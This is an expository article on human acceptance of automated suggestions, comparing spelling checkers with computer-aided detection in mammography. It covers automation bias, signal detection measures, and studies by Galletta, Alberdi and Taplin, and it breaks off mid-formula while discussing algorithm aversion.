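# Human acceptance of automated suggestions in spelling checking and medical image reading

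## Two kinds of automated aid and how acceptance is measured

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, includes research on human acceptance of automated suggestions. The suggestions come from software that offers advice but leaves the decision to a person, which researchers call a decision aid, or an aid. They mainly study when people follow the advice, when they overrule it, and whether they choose well.

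Much of this research concerns two aids. The spelling and grammar checker underlines words that may be wrong. Computer-aided detection (CAD), on sale for mammography since 1998, marks areas of a breast X-ray that may show cancer. Both put marks, called flags here, on an item, and a person decides what to do about each one. Errors matter far more in mammography, where an overlooked cancer can kill. But experiments with spelling checkers cost far less than experiments with radiologists, and some researchers study spelling checkers in the hope of learning how radiologists use CAD.

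### From the flag to the decision

Microsoft Word checks text in the background as a person types. It puts a red squiggly line under possible spelling errors and a blue one under possible grammatical errors, as Microsoft's *Check spelling and grammar in Office* explains. The writer, often in the middle of a sentence, can keep typing or stop to deal with the flagged word, usually by right-clicking it to open a menu with a suggestion. According to Microsoft's *Check grammar, spelling, and more in Word*, the writer can then accept the suggestion, ignore it once, or turn off checks for that type of issue. The writer can also add a surname or technical term missing from the software's dictionary, or retype a word by hand. Those who prefer to finish a draft first can press F7 to go through the flagged items one by one.

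Reading a mammogram with CAD is a more formal procedure. The reader, a radiologist or other trained person who interprets medical images, has to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the typical sequence in *Computer Aided Detection*. The reader first interprets the mammogram as usual, without help. They then switch on the tool and look at a digitized copy on which the software has marked regions of interest. They check whether any marked region contains anything they missed the first time, and finally confirm or revise their original assessment.

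These routines differ in two ways that affect how one can measure acceptance. First, a writer settles each flag separately, whereas a reader may face several marks on one mammogram and gives a single answer about the woman. Second, the checker's underlines appear during the work, while CAD in its classic form shows its marks only after the reader has formed an opinion. Newer image aids often show their marks from the start, which radiologists call concurrent reading. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these products, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists timing, along with the number, size and shape of the marks, among the factors that may change how well clinicians perform.

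### Marking a place and proposing an answer

A spelling checker underlines a possible error in red and offers a replacement in a menu. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) makes the same distinction between locating a problem and giving further advice about it. Computer-assisted detection devices direct attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. Computer-assisted diagnosis devices add an assessment, such as the probability that a marked lung nodule is malignant.

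CAD for mammography began as a tool that only marked regions, leaving the reader to classify them. Current products tend to mark and classify. The *DEVICE* entry for Transpara in AccessGUDID, the US government's register of medical devices, lists three outputs: the locations of suspicious regions, a score for the likelihood of cancer in each, and a score for the whole examination.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of how screening programmes integrate AI, distinguishes between software that shows marks during reading, software that sorts examinations by risk (triage), and software that replaces one of two human readers. Only the first resembles a spelling checker, because the other two give the reader no flag to accept.

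Experimenters can also limit a spelling checker to marking possible errors. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) had 47 people edit texts with a simulated checker that highlighted words in red. It offered no corrections, because those would have introduced a confounding factor. Participants had to supply the right spelling themselves, much as a reader of medical images has to interpret a marked area.

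They also scored each edit in two ways. "Correct detection" credits any attempt to fix a misspelled word, while "correct result" requires the right word. Someone who finds "ellicit" where the sentence needs "illicit", and changes it to "elicit", has detected the error without correcting it. The same distinction applies in mammography. Gadala and colleagues cite an earlier study by Alberdi's group in which 13.5% of recall decisions rested on features other than the ones that indicated cancer. A reader might recall a woman with a mass in her right breast because of something in her left. Most studies would count that as a success, although a biopsy of the left breast would find nothing.

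### Four outcomes and two errors

An aid can do one of four things with each item it examines. It can flag a real error or disease (a correct flag), flag something correct or healthy (a false flag), miss a real error or disease (a missed target), or leave a correct or healthy item alone. Sensitivity and specificity measure the aid's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real targets it flags, and specificity is the share of correct or healthy items it leaves alone. The same measures apply to the person's final decisions, which can be more or less accurate than the aid's output.

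No aid avoids both missed targets and false flags. Lowering the alerting threshold, so that weaker evidence raises a flag, catches more targets but also produces more false flags. The makers of early CAD accepted many false flags in order to miss few cancers. Alberdi and colleagues report that the market leader of the time had a sensitivity of up to 90% and, in one study, an average of 2.06 prompts per case.

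A missed target needs a more careful definition for images than for text. A spelling checker that only looks words up in a dictionary misses "form" typed for "from" and leaves it unmarked. With a mammogram, the aid may mark several places and still miss the cancer. Alberdi and colleagues therefore score the aid as wrong on a cancer if it places no prompts or places them only in areas without the cancer.

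An aid's mistakes can lead to two kinds of human error. An omission error occurs when a person overlooks a target because the aid did not flag it, as when a reader does not recall a woman for further tests because CAD did not mark her cancer. A commission error occurs when a person acts on a wrong flag or suggestion, as when a writer changes a correctly spelled word or a reader recalls a healthy woman because of a false prompt.

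These terms come from flight-simulator studies of the late 1990s. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated scenarios where they could make either error. In *Automation*, Skitka reported a related experiment with 80 students. Of the six events that the monitoring aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

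A comparison group is essential because the aid does not cause every error people make while using it. A reader who misses an unmarked cancer might have missed it anyway, and a reader who recalls a healthy woman over a marked shadow might have worried about it without the mark. In the strict sense, automation bias covers only the errors that people make with an aid and would not have made without it. This comparison is not always possible for commission errors. The students in Skitka's experiment followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong directives, even though they knew that their other instruments were fully accurate. There is no baseline for this figure, because students without the aid received no directives. An aid can also induce errors and still improve performance overall. Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, and those without it to about 84.

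### Why a raw acceptance rate says little

The simplest measure of acceptance is the share of flags that a person acts on. Software can log this share automatically, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains 20 misspellings, and a checker catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of the correctly spelled words. The checker raises 18 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so about 65% of its flags are right.

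Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and six have cancer. An aid with the same 90% sensitivity marks 40% of the healthy cases. On average, it flags 5.4 women with cancer and about 398 healthy women, so about 1.3% of the women it flags have cancer.

| Outcome of the aid | 1,000 words, 20 misspelled | 1,000 women, 6 with cancer | Error it can induce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 18 | 5.4 | – |
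| False flag | 9.8 | 397.6 | Commission |
| Missed target | 2 | 0.6 | Omission |
| Correct absence of a flag | 970.2 | 596.4 | – |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 1.3% | |
| Share of unflagged items that are sound | 99.8% | 99.9% | |

The figures are illustrative, but the base rate (how common real targets are among all the items examined) is realistic. MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial, compared AI-supported screening with standard reading by two radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the trial's interim results as 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0. The assumption that the aid marks 40% of healthy cases is probably too low for early CAD, which produced two prompts per case.

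The general formula, with b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the share of sound items that the aid wrongly flags, is:

share of flags that are right = s·b / [s·b + f·(1 − b)]

Both b and f differ between the two tasks, but the difference in f has a larger effect on the share of flags that are right. If the mammography aid wrongly flagged only 1% of healthy women, as the checker does with correctly spelled words, 35% of its flags would be right. If the checker wrongly flagged 40% of correctly spelled words, the share of its flags that are right would drop from 65% to about 4%, and most people would presumably switch it off.

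A sensible user should therefore accept flags at very different rates in the two tasks. A writer may be right to act on two underlines in three. An image reader who acted on two flagged cases in three would recall more than 260 women per 1,000, whereas the recall rates in MASAI were 22 and 20 per 1,000. Even if the aid had flagged all 22 recalled women, the reader would have accepted only about 5% of its flags, which is ordinary for an image reader but would look like neglect in a writer.

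The rate differs even between the laboratory and the clinic. Experimenters cannot easily collect enough cases when only six in 1,000 women have cancer, so they use samples with a higher proportion of cancers. Alberdi and colleagues describe a British study with 60 cancers among 180 cases. On such a set, the aid in the example would be right in 53% of flagged cases instead of 1.3%, with no change to the software.

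Raw acceptance rates also don't show how good the choices were. Two writers who each accept 18 of the checker's 28 flags have the same acceptance rate, even if one accepts all 18 correct flags and rejects the 10 false ones, while the other accepts all 10 false flags and only 8 of the correct ones. The second writer spoils 10 good words and leaves 10 flagged misspellings uncorrected.

A rate that counts only flags cannot capture omission errors, which result from a missing flag. The last row of the table suggests why people might rely on the absence of a flag. In both tasks, almost all unflagged words are correct and unflagged women healthy, so a person who stops checking unflagged items will seldom discover a mistake.

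### Separating judgment from readiness to accept

Psychologists commonly use signal detection theory to separate how well people choose from how often they accept. The theory, which they first applied to the perception of faint signals, describes any task in which a person must tell two kinds of thing apart on imperfect evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the reasoning, which can be applied to advice. A person accepts a piece of advice if it seems sound enough to pass a personal cut-off. Correct advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice, but the two ranges overlap, so wherever the cut-off lies, the person will usually accept some wrong advice and reject some correct advice.

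Let H be the share of correct advice that the person accepts, and F the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The two measures are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), shows how well the person tells correct advice from wrong advice. It is 0 when the person cannot tell them apart, and higher values mean greater ability. The second, c, is the person's cut-off for accepting advice. A value of 0 favours neither acceptance nor rejection, a negative value means a general readiness to accept advice (bias toward the aid), and a positive value means a general reluctance.

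A person who accepts 90% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of about −0.51, since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25. The d′ value means that the average impressions left by correct and wrong advice lie about one and a half standard deviations apart. By a conversion that Stanislaw and Todorov give, this person would pick the correct advice about 86% of the time if shown one correct and one wrong piece side by side. The c value means that the cut-off sits about half a standard deviation toward acceptance. With the same ability to tell correct advice from wrong but no bias, the person would accept 78% of correct advice and 22% of wrong advice.

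If this person used both aids in the example with the same d′ and c, they would accept 72% of the spelling flags and 41% of the flagged mammograms. Their attitude would be the same in both tasks, so the difference in raw rates would be misleading. That attitude would also be a poor one for screening, because it leads to 164 recalls per 1,000 women. To bring recalls down to about 22 with the same d′, the person would have to move c to roughly +0.9, and would then act on only 45% of the correct flags. Using the same c in both tasks is therefore not necessarily sensible. A careful user ought to be more reluctant to accept flags where most are false, though the harm of missing a cancer is a reason to accept more of them.

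In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they adopted correct advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. Those pooled rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4, meaning that people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about +0.6, meaning that they leaned toward their own opinion. Experiments at the University of Bath use the same approach.

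Berger and colleagues counted only advice that contradicted the person. Counting all accepted advice would overstate the aid's influence, because it would include cases such as an underlined typing slip that the writer would have caught anyway. The stricter count requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Mammogram readers can provide this record by interpreting the image before switching on CAD. When a spelling checker runs during typing, there is no such record, so experimenters have to estimate its effect by comparison with other people who work without it.

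Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is independent of bias only if the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, and simple accept-or-reject data are not enough to test this. The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This can happen in screening, where 1,000 women yield five or six correct flags and a reader may well accept all of them. One common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of accepted correct advice and accepted wrong advice, and 1 to the total of each kind of advice, before calculating H and F.

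These measures let a researcher compare writers with radiologists without mistaking a difference in base rates for a difference in attitude. Researchers disagree about whether findings about one aid predict how people will behave with the other. Gadala and colleagues regard spelling as a useful starting point because both tasks require a person to detect a pattern and weigh it against experience of the aid's mistakes. They add that the size and direction of the effects need testing for each aid. Other researchers find that people treat advice differently when nobody can be sure of the right answer, which happens often with a shadow on a mammogram but rarely with a misspelled word.

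## The case that people treat both aids alike

The argument for applying findings about spelling checkers to mammography is that in both tasks, the person weighs an impression that something is wrong against experience of the aid's mistakes. Gadala and colleagues accept that the details differ, and that recognizing a misspelled word and recognizing a tumour may even involve different parts of the brain. But they think the mind may well do this weighing in much the same way.

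Gadala and colleagues conclude that if an experiment with a spelling checker reveals a mechanism that leads people into error, researchers have a reason to look for the same mechanism among radiologists. The overall effect may still differ, because several mechanisms operate at once and some work in opposite directions. Gadala and colleagues give the example of collision alarms in cars, where frequent false alarms might teach expert drivers to ignore true ones. Or experts might dismiss false alarms without effort, while novices brake sharply at each one. Only tests of the particular alarm with its likely drivers can show which reaction matters more.

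*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) places spelling checkers in a wide class of alerting systems that includes collision warnings, patient monitors and CAD. Users of these systems can also see the raw material, such as a page of text, a radar screen or an X-ray.

Finding spelling errors is partly a matter of perception, like reading mammograms, because writers overlook errors that they know how to correct. Gadala's doctoral thesis *Automation Bias* (2017) describes a 2004 experiment in which Figueredo and colleagues gave people an essay to check, first without marks and then with every error marked. A third of the errors that average spellers corrected in the marked copy were ones they had not noticed in the unmarked copy. Some of those corrections may have been guesses, since a mark often makes the right spelling easy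 to work out. Still, the result suggests that a spelling checker, like CAD, partly makes up for lapses of attention.

Studying CAD costs much more than studying spelling checkers. Gadala and colleagues gave each volunteer an £8 voucher, whereas a comparable study of CAD needs hours of radiologists' time and a set of mammograms whose outcomes doctors have confirmed by biopsy or later screening.

### Students and a business letter

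The main evidence from spelling is an experiment published in 2005 by Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues. It was still the only published study of automation bias with a spelling checker when Gadala reviewed the research in 2017.

Galletta and colleagues asked 65 students, 33 undergraduates and 32 graduates, to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them and off for the other 28. The researchers also used scores on a standard admissions test to divide the students at the median into strong and weak writers.

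The letter contained fifteen test items: five real errors that the checker flagged, five correct passages that it wrongly flagged, and five real errors that it missed. CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* gives an example of both kinds of checker mistake. The letter recommended a Michael Bales, adding that "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." The checker treated "Bales" as a plural and suggested changing "has" to "have", but it missed "rolls", which should have been "roles". Other missed errors included "fined" for "find" and "Web sight" for "Web site".

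The researchers counted the errors of each type that remained when a student had finished. For the false flags, they counted correct passages into which the student had introduced an error. They expected the checker's mistakes to harm weak writers most, because weak writers would be less able to notice when the checker was wrong.

Weak and strong writers both corrected more of the flagged errors with the checker on, and the weak writers improved enough to match the strong ones. But both groups did worse on the false flags with the checker on, because they followed its suggestions and changed correct text. Strong writers were not significantly better than weak ones at resisting these wrong suggestions.

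The surprising result concerned errors that the checker did not flag. Strong writers found many more of these than weak writers did when the checker was off. When it was on, strong writers left about twice as many uncorrected and did no better than weak writers. Gadala describes the effect on weak writers as close to nil. They missed many of these errors even without the checker, so their results had less room to get worse.

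Early accounts of the experiment can mislead because they cover only the 33 undergraduates. In *Cognitive fit and an intelligent agent for a word processor*, Galletta, Everard and colleagues (2003) warned mainly of harm to people with weaker English. The later article, with twice as many participants, put more weight on the harm to strong writers. CBS News reports that, among the undergraduates, strong writers averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while weak writers averaged 12.3 and 17. The averages of 16 and 17 exceed the number of test items in the letter, so they must include something else and can't be compared with the scores for the full sample.

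A small master's project at City University in London produced a similar pattern. As Gadala recounts, Gray (2012) had people correct text without a checker, then with a fully accurate one, and finally with one that made mistakes. The faulty checker improved the work of weak writers but made the work of half the strong writers worse. Because everyone used the faulty checker last, fatigue or misplaced confidence gained from using the accurate checker could have affected the results.

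### Cancers that CAD had missed

The closest parallel in mammography is *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues. They wanted to estimate how often readers go wrong when CAD misses a cancer. An earlier British trial of CAD had included only about 16 such cases, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases in which 30 of the women had cancer. CAD had marked the cancer correctly in ten of these women, marked only other places in eleven, and marked nothing in nine.

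Twenty readers from the British trial examined this set with CAD. The aid had missed roughly 30% of the cancers in the trial, but here it missed two-thirds. The researchers did not tell the readers about the change, and they made the new set resemble the old ones so that it would seem like a continuation. Some readers seem not to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought that CAD had missed the same share of cancers as before. Five found its prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting.

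The study originally had no comparison group. But the readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial, and the researchers could not tell whether CAD had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see. They therefore recruited 19 other readers to examine the same mammograms without CAD, and this group recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

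Both explanations were partly true. Six senior readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and from their answers the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it.

| Cancers | Number | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
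| CAD marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| CAD marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |
| *Without the six probably invisible cancers:* | | | |
| CAD marked only other places | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| CAD marked nothing | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| All visible cancers | 24 | 61% | 73% |

The gap was widest where CAD had marked nothing. Readers using CAD recalled 33% of the visible cancers on those mammograms, compared with 54% for readers without it, though this comparison rests on only five mammograms. The result resembles that for the strong writers, who also missed errors they would probably have found without the checker.

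The two groups of readers may also have differed from the start, because the researchers added the second group as an afterthought and could not assign readers at random. Even when CAD had marked the cancer correctly (first row of the table), readers with CAD recalled fewer of the women than readers without it. The difference of nine percentage points was not statistically significant, but CAD's misses can't explain it. If it reflects a general difference between the groups, the effect of an absent mark across all nine unmarked cancers shrinks from 25 points to about 16.

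Readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women. Their specificity was 90%, against 86% for the others, though this difference was not significant either. The measures from signal detection theory can be applied to recalls instead of advice, with H as the share of women with cancer whom the readers recall and F as the share of healthy women they recall. The readers' ability to tell the two groups apart, d′, is then about 1.33 with CAD and 1.55 without. Their cut-off, c, is about 0.62 with CAD and 0.31 without, so the readers with CAD required stronger evidence before recalling anyone. That change in cut-off alone would have lowered sensitivity from 68% to about 56%, which accounts for most of the drop. These rough figures, calculated from group averages, suggest that readers with CAD were mainly more reluctant to recall, and only slightly worse at recognizing cancer.

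Four of the nine cancers that CAD left unmarked were probably invisible, and these support the same conclusion. The percentages in the table imply that readers without CAD recalled these four women in about 27 of 76 decisions, and readers with CAD in about 5 of 80. CAD can hardly have caused readers to overlook cancers that were probably invisible. The readers without CAD were presumably reacting to something else, since the judges described these films as dense and mostly of poor quality. Readers with CAD seem to have let such doubtful films pass.

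### The same radiologists with and without CAD

In a 2006 study, Stephen Taplin and colleagues at Seattle's Group Health Cooperative, a health care system, avoided comparing different groups by having 19 radiologists read the same 341 mammograms twice, once with CAD and once without. The two sessions were six months apart, according to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*. The set included 114 women who developed breast cancer within a year, 113 who developed it between 13 months and two years later, and 114 who remained free of it for two years.

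Taplin and colleagues drew their cases at random from more than 56,000 screening mammograms (Medical Xpress, *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms*, 2006), rather than choosing cancers on which CAD had failed. Cancer was still far more common in the set than in ordinary screening, but the mix of marked and unmarked lesions was closer to what radiologists see at work.

Overall, CAD made almost no difference to the detection of cancers that appeared within a year. The radiologists identified 63.2% without it and 62% with it. But the familiar pattern appears when Patient Care Online separates the cancers by whether CAD had marked them. Sensitivity for unmarked lesions fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it, while sensitivity for marked lesions barely changed, from 82.7% to 83.1%. The pattern was similar for cancers that appeared in the second year, and in both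 periods the difference in CAD's effect between marked and unmarked lesions was statistically significant.

The drop of about seven points is much smaller than the 21 points Alberdi and colleagues measured for their visible unmarked cancers. It is also more trustworthy, because each radiologist served as their own comparison. Taplin thought the radiologists may have been deferring to CAD over their own interpretation. These radiologists, too, recalled fewer healthy women when they used CAD, perhaps because of the same caution that delayed some women's diagnoses. Specificity rose from 72% to 75%, which Medical Xpress equates to 30 in every thousand women avoiding further tests.

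### Why people miss what the aid misses

Galletta told CBS News, "It's not a software problem, it's a behavior problem." He and his colleagues wrote that strong writers behaved as if they were too lazy to look for errors the checker had missed. The researchers suspected that people overestimate computers' competence and are glad to avoid the effort of checking. Experience may not correct this habit, because nothing on the screen marks the errors that the checker misses.

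Human factors researchers usually call this complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, describes it as overlapping with automation bias, with attention central to both. On this account, people miss the target because they search less thoroughly. For example, a writer skims the words that aren't underlined, and a radiologist looks only briefly at a breast the software hasn't marked.

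Alberdi and colleagues accept that this may happen but object to treating it as the whole explanation. They point out that the word "complacency" implies that the person is at fault, when the cause may be the design of the aid. They also note that readers can make these errors while saying that they distrust CAD. For example, examining many false prompts may leave them too little time and attention for the rest of the image.

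Alberdi and colleagues propose another explanation, in which the reader sees the abnormality but can't decide what it is. The reader then checks for a CAD prompt, finds none, and takes this as reassurance. Their handbook chapter cites observations by Hartswood and colleagues of readers who used CAD in this way. One said of an ambiguous case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but decided to recall the woman after seeing the prompt. Others treated the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall, which CAD's official labelling warned against.

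Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, call such reliance arguably rational for healthy women, since cases without prompts are nearly always normal. The readers had also learned the habit under different conditions. In the British trial, only one or two of the unmarked cases in each set of 60 were cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had warned the readers that treating an unmarked case as normal would now be wrong a third of the time.

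Alberdi and colleagues describe another possibility that involves no obvious breach of the rules. A reader who works alone may recall a woman because of a faintly suspicious shadow. If the same reader knows that CAD will follow, they may judge the shadow probably harmless and wait to see whether a prompt appears. If none does, the woman gets no further tests, even though the reader has obeyed the instruction not to change a decision from "recall" to "no recall" because a prompt is missing. Alberdi and colleagues also suggest why a sensible reader might do this. CAD's prompts lead to some extra recalls, and a screening programme can handle only so many, so the reader compensates by becoming stricter about other recalls.

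These explanations predict different things. If complacency is the cause, people should spend less time looking at the missed target. If they use a missing flag to settle doubts, they should look at the target, hesitate and then dismiss it. If they become stricter because they expect help, the judgments they record before the aid reveals its flags should already be stricter. Counts of missed errors and cancers can't separate these explanations, but recordings of where people look, such as those in a 2026 eye-tracking study, provide more direct evidence.

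Gadala has shown how doubt could produce Galletta's result even if writers aren't lazy. If a writer notices "stationary" in a letter where it should say "stationery", what happens next depends on what the writer knows.

| The writer | Checker off | Checker on, error not flagged | Checker on, error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the right word | Corrects it | Corrects it | Corrects it |
| Is unsure | May correct it | Leaves it | Corrects it |
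| Does not know | Leaves it | Leaves it | May change it, perhaps wrongly |

When a spelling checker misses an error, it harms only writers who are unsure of the word, because the absence of a flag makes them more likely to leave it alone. If strong writers were unsure of the five unflagged words in Galletta's letter and weak writers did not know them at all, the checker would harm only the strong writers. Gadala suggests that the same reasoning may apply to cancers that skilled readers find ambiguous and less skilled readers never notice.

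This shows that Galletta's numbers do not prove laziness, but the explanation fits his letter poorly. It assumes that anyone who knows the right word will correct the error, so it excludes writers who know the word but have stopped looking. The known examples of missed errors were also not difficult words. Few students with high verbal scores can have been in doubt about "please fined attached". They more likely read past it, as complacency would predict. In the mammography studies, by contrast, the lower recall rate among healthy women and the fall in recalls for cancers that were probably invisible suggest that readers who were in doubt chose not to recall.

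### How close the match is

That difference matters for the carry-over argument, which depends on similar mechanisms as well as similar results. An experimenter who studied only spelling might conclude that people need reminding to keep looking, but that would do little for a radiologist who has looked at the shadow and needs to decide what it is. The timing of the flags may matter too, since a mammogram reader makes a first judgment before seeing them and can relax it, whereas Galletta's students saw the checker's underlines from the start.

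The evidence that people respond alike to false flags is weaker still. Galletta's students spoiled correct text when the checker flagged it, but Alberdi's readers did not recall more healthy women when CAD had placed false prompts on their mammograms. If anything, they recalled fewer. This was not a strong test, though, because the researchers wanted to study missed cancers and deliberately kept the number of false prompts close to that of the British trial.

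The similarity that Gadala and colleagues cite between the two fields is that more skilled people were more likely to miss what the aid had missed. The mammography evidence for this comes from a later reanalysis of the British trial, since Alberdi and colleagues did not separate readers by skill in their 2004 studies. Gadala and colleagues also see a similarity in the effect of false flags, which misled less skilled people more in both fields. In the letter experiment, however, the difference between strong and weak writers was small and not statistically significant.

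No one predicted the match. Galletta and colleagues had expected weak writers to suffer most, and Alberdi and colleagues had not planned to compare readers with and without CAD. Gadala and colleagues compared the findings after both teams had published them. With several groups of people and several types of error, some resemblance between two studies is likely to arise by chance, especially when one of them had 65 students split into four groups and only five items of each type per student. Gadala and colleagues say only that experience supports their argument "to some extent".

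The finding about missed targets holds up despite these objections. Writers and radiologists using an aid both caught fewer of the targets it left unmarked than people working without it did. Taplin's radiologists caught fewer even than they did in their own unaided readings. This is a good reason to test any new image aid for the same effect. It is little help in predicting the size of the effect, which depends partly on how many of the unmarked targets people would have found doubtful anyway.

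## The case that uncertain decisions change how people treat advice

Research on forecasting gives a reason to expect people to treat a spelling checker and an image aid differently. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. They used "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, including simple statistical models as well as AI. They acknowledged that researchers knew very little about when and why people avoid algorithms.

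In later work, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people are more likely to reject an algorithm when the outcome is hard to predict. If the same is true of decision aids, radiologists are likely to resist CAD's marks on doubtful shadows more than writers resist underlines on misspelled words. An experiment on spelling would then be a poor guide to what radiologists do.

### Why a worse forecaster can feel better

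In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with 4,820 participants. They propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers them less. The difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts off by 10 and by 12. Someone who feels errors this way will risk a bad miss for a chance of being exactly right.

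Suppose the loss people feel from an error is the square root of its size. An algorithm that is always off by 4 has a felt loss of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half has a larger average error (4.5), but their felt loss is 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. People would therefore prefer the person's forecasts, even though they are less accurate on average. To overcome that preference, the algorithm would have to be off by less than 2.25 each time, which is half the person's average error.

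The example above also works with a curve that bends less than a square root. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, writes the felt loss as e^α, where e is the error, though only as an illustration. An α of 1 counts every unit of error equally, and an α of 0.5 gives the square root. In the example, the person feels like the better choice whenever α is below about 0.85.

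Uncertainty affects how people treat an algorithm's advice because it makes the algorithm less likely to be exactly right. In a predictable task, a good algorithm is nearly always correct, so people have little to gain by gambling on human judgment. When outcomes are partly random, even the best possible algorithm is seldom exactly right, but people can still imagine that their own forecast will be.

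According to an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, they tested this by giving participants forecasting tasks with different amounts of uncertainty. Participants could choose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, more participants chose their own predictions. They did so even when they recognized that the algorithm did better on average, because they thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect.

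People show a similar preference when both options are models, so loyalty to human judgment can't be the whole explanation. In another of the experiments, participants paid more to upgrade to a model with better odds of a perfect forecast than to upgrade to models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

Dietvorst's 2025 paper adds 16 studies, one of which closely resembles the choice between one's own judgment and an aid. In that study, 501 people recruited online learned to predict the output of a "number machine" from three inputs. In each of 20 practice rounds, they made a prediction and then saw a statistical model's prediction and the right answer. They then chose whether their own next prediction or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 minus 10 cents for each unit of error.

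Half the participants could choose a model that had always been off by 1. The others could choose one that had been exactly right about half the time and off by 2 otherwise. Both versions offered the same expected bonus, but 51% of participants chose the model when it was sometimes exactly right, compared with 36% when it was always off by 1. The participants' own predictions were off by 1.77 on average, so most of those who rejected the model could expect to lose money. Almost half rejected even the more popular version, which suggests that people had other reasons for preferring their own judgment.

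Most people, however, will give up the chance of a perfect answer to avoid large errors. In a further study, one model was always off by 1, while the other was exactly right in two rounds out of ten and off by 4 or 8 in the rest. Of 504 participants, 92% chose the model that was always off by 1.

This theory is hard to apply to CAD because the experiments used numerical forecasts, which can be slightly or badly wrong, whereas a decision to recall a woman is either right or wrong, as is the spelling of most words. If the error e can only be 0 or 1, then e^α is also 0 or 1, whatever α is. The average felt loss is then the share of wrong decisions, and a person with diminishing sensitivity should choose the more accurate source like anyone else. The theory fits aids that estimate a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, better than aids that mark a place.

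People's belief that their own judgment is more likely to be right may carry over to yes-or-no decisions. But the participants in the 2025 studies were laypeople who made a single choice for a small bonus. Dietvorst suggests that people who make many predictions at once may care more about avoiding large errors, and a radiologist reading a long list of mammograms is closer to that situation.

### What separates a shadow from a misspelling

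Uncertainty could also affect acceptance regardless of the size of an error, most obviously through feedback. A writer who doubts a red underline can look the word up, and soon learns that the checker is unreliable on surnames. A mammogram reader waits longer to find out whether the advice was right. If the reader recalls the woman for more tests, a biopsy may settle the question within weeks. If not, the answer may come only when a cancer appears months or years later, and the reader may never hear of it.

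Slow feedback makes it harder to learn whether an aid deserves trust. Alberdi and colleagues cite experiments in which people's trust fell sharply once they noticed an aid's errors. Mammogram readers see many prompts that look wrong to them, but rarely discover that CAD has missed a cancer. They may therefore undervalue its prompts and be too reassured when it gives none.

Alberdi and colleagues point out that the studies also differ in whether people could check the advice. The students in Skitka's study could check the aid's messages against reliable instruments, and seem to have used the aid to save themselves that work. Mammogram readers in the British studies had no such instruments, only the X-ray films and CAD's output. A second radiologist, if there is one, offers another opinion on the same image.

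A spelling checker is more like the simulated cockpit than like CAD, because its user can check a suggestion against a reliable source, the dictionary. Someone who follows a wrong spelling suggestion has usually skipped this easy check. But someone reading a medical image who lets a CAD prompt settle a doubtful case may be making sensible use of the only other evidence available.

The costs of error differ too. Alberdi and colleagues regard a missed cancer as a more severe failure than a needless recall, although needless recalls can cause psychological and physical harm and are expensive. Let m be the harm of leaving a real target alone, k the harm of acting on something correct or healthy, and p the probability that the target is real. Acting does less harm on average than not acting when:

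p > k / (k + m)

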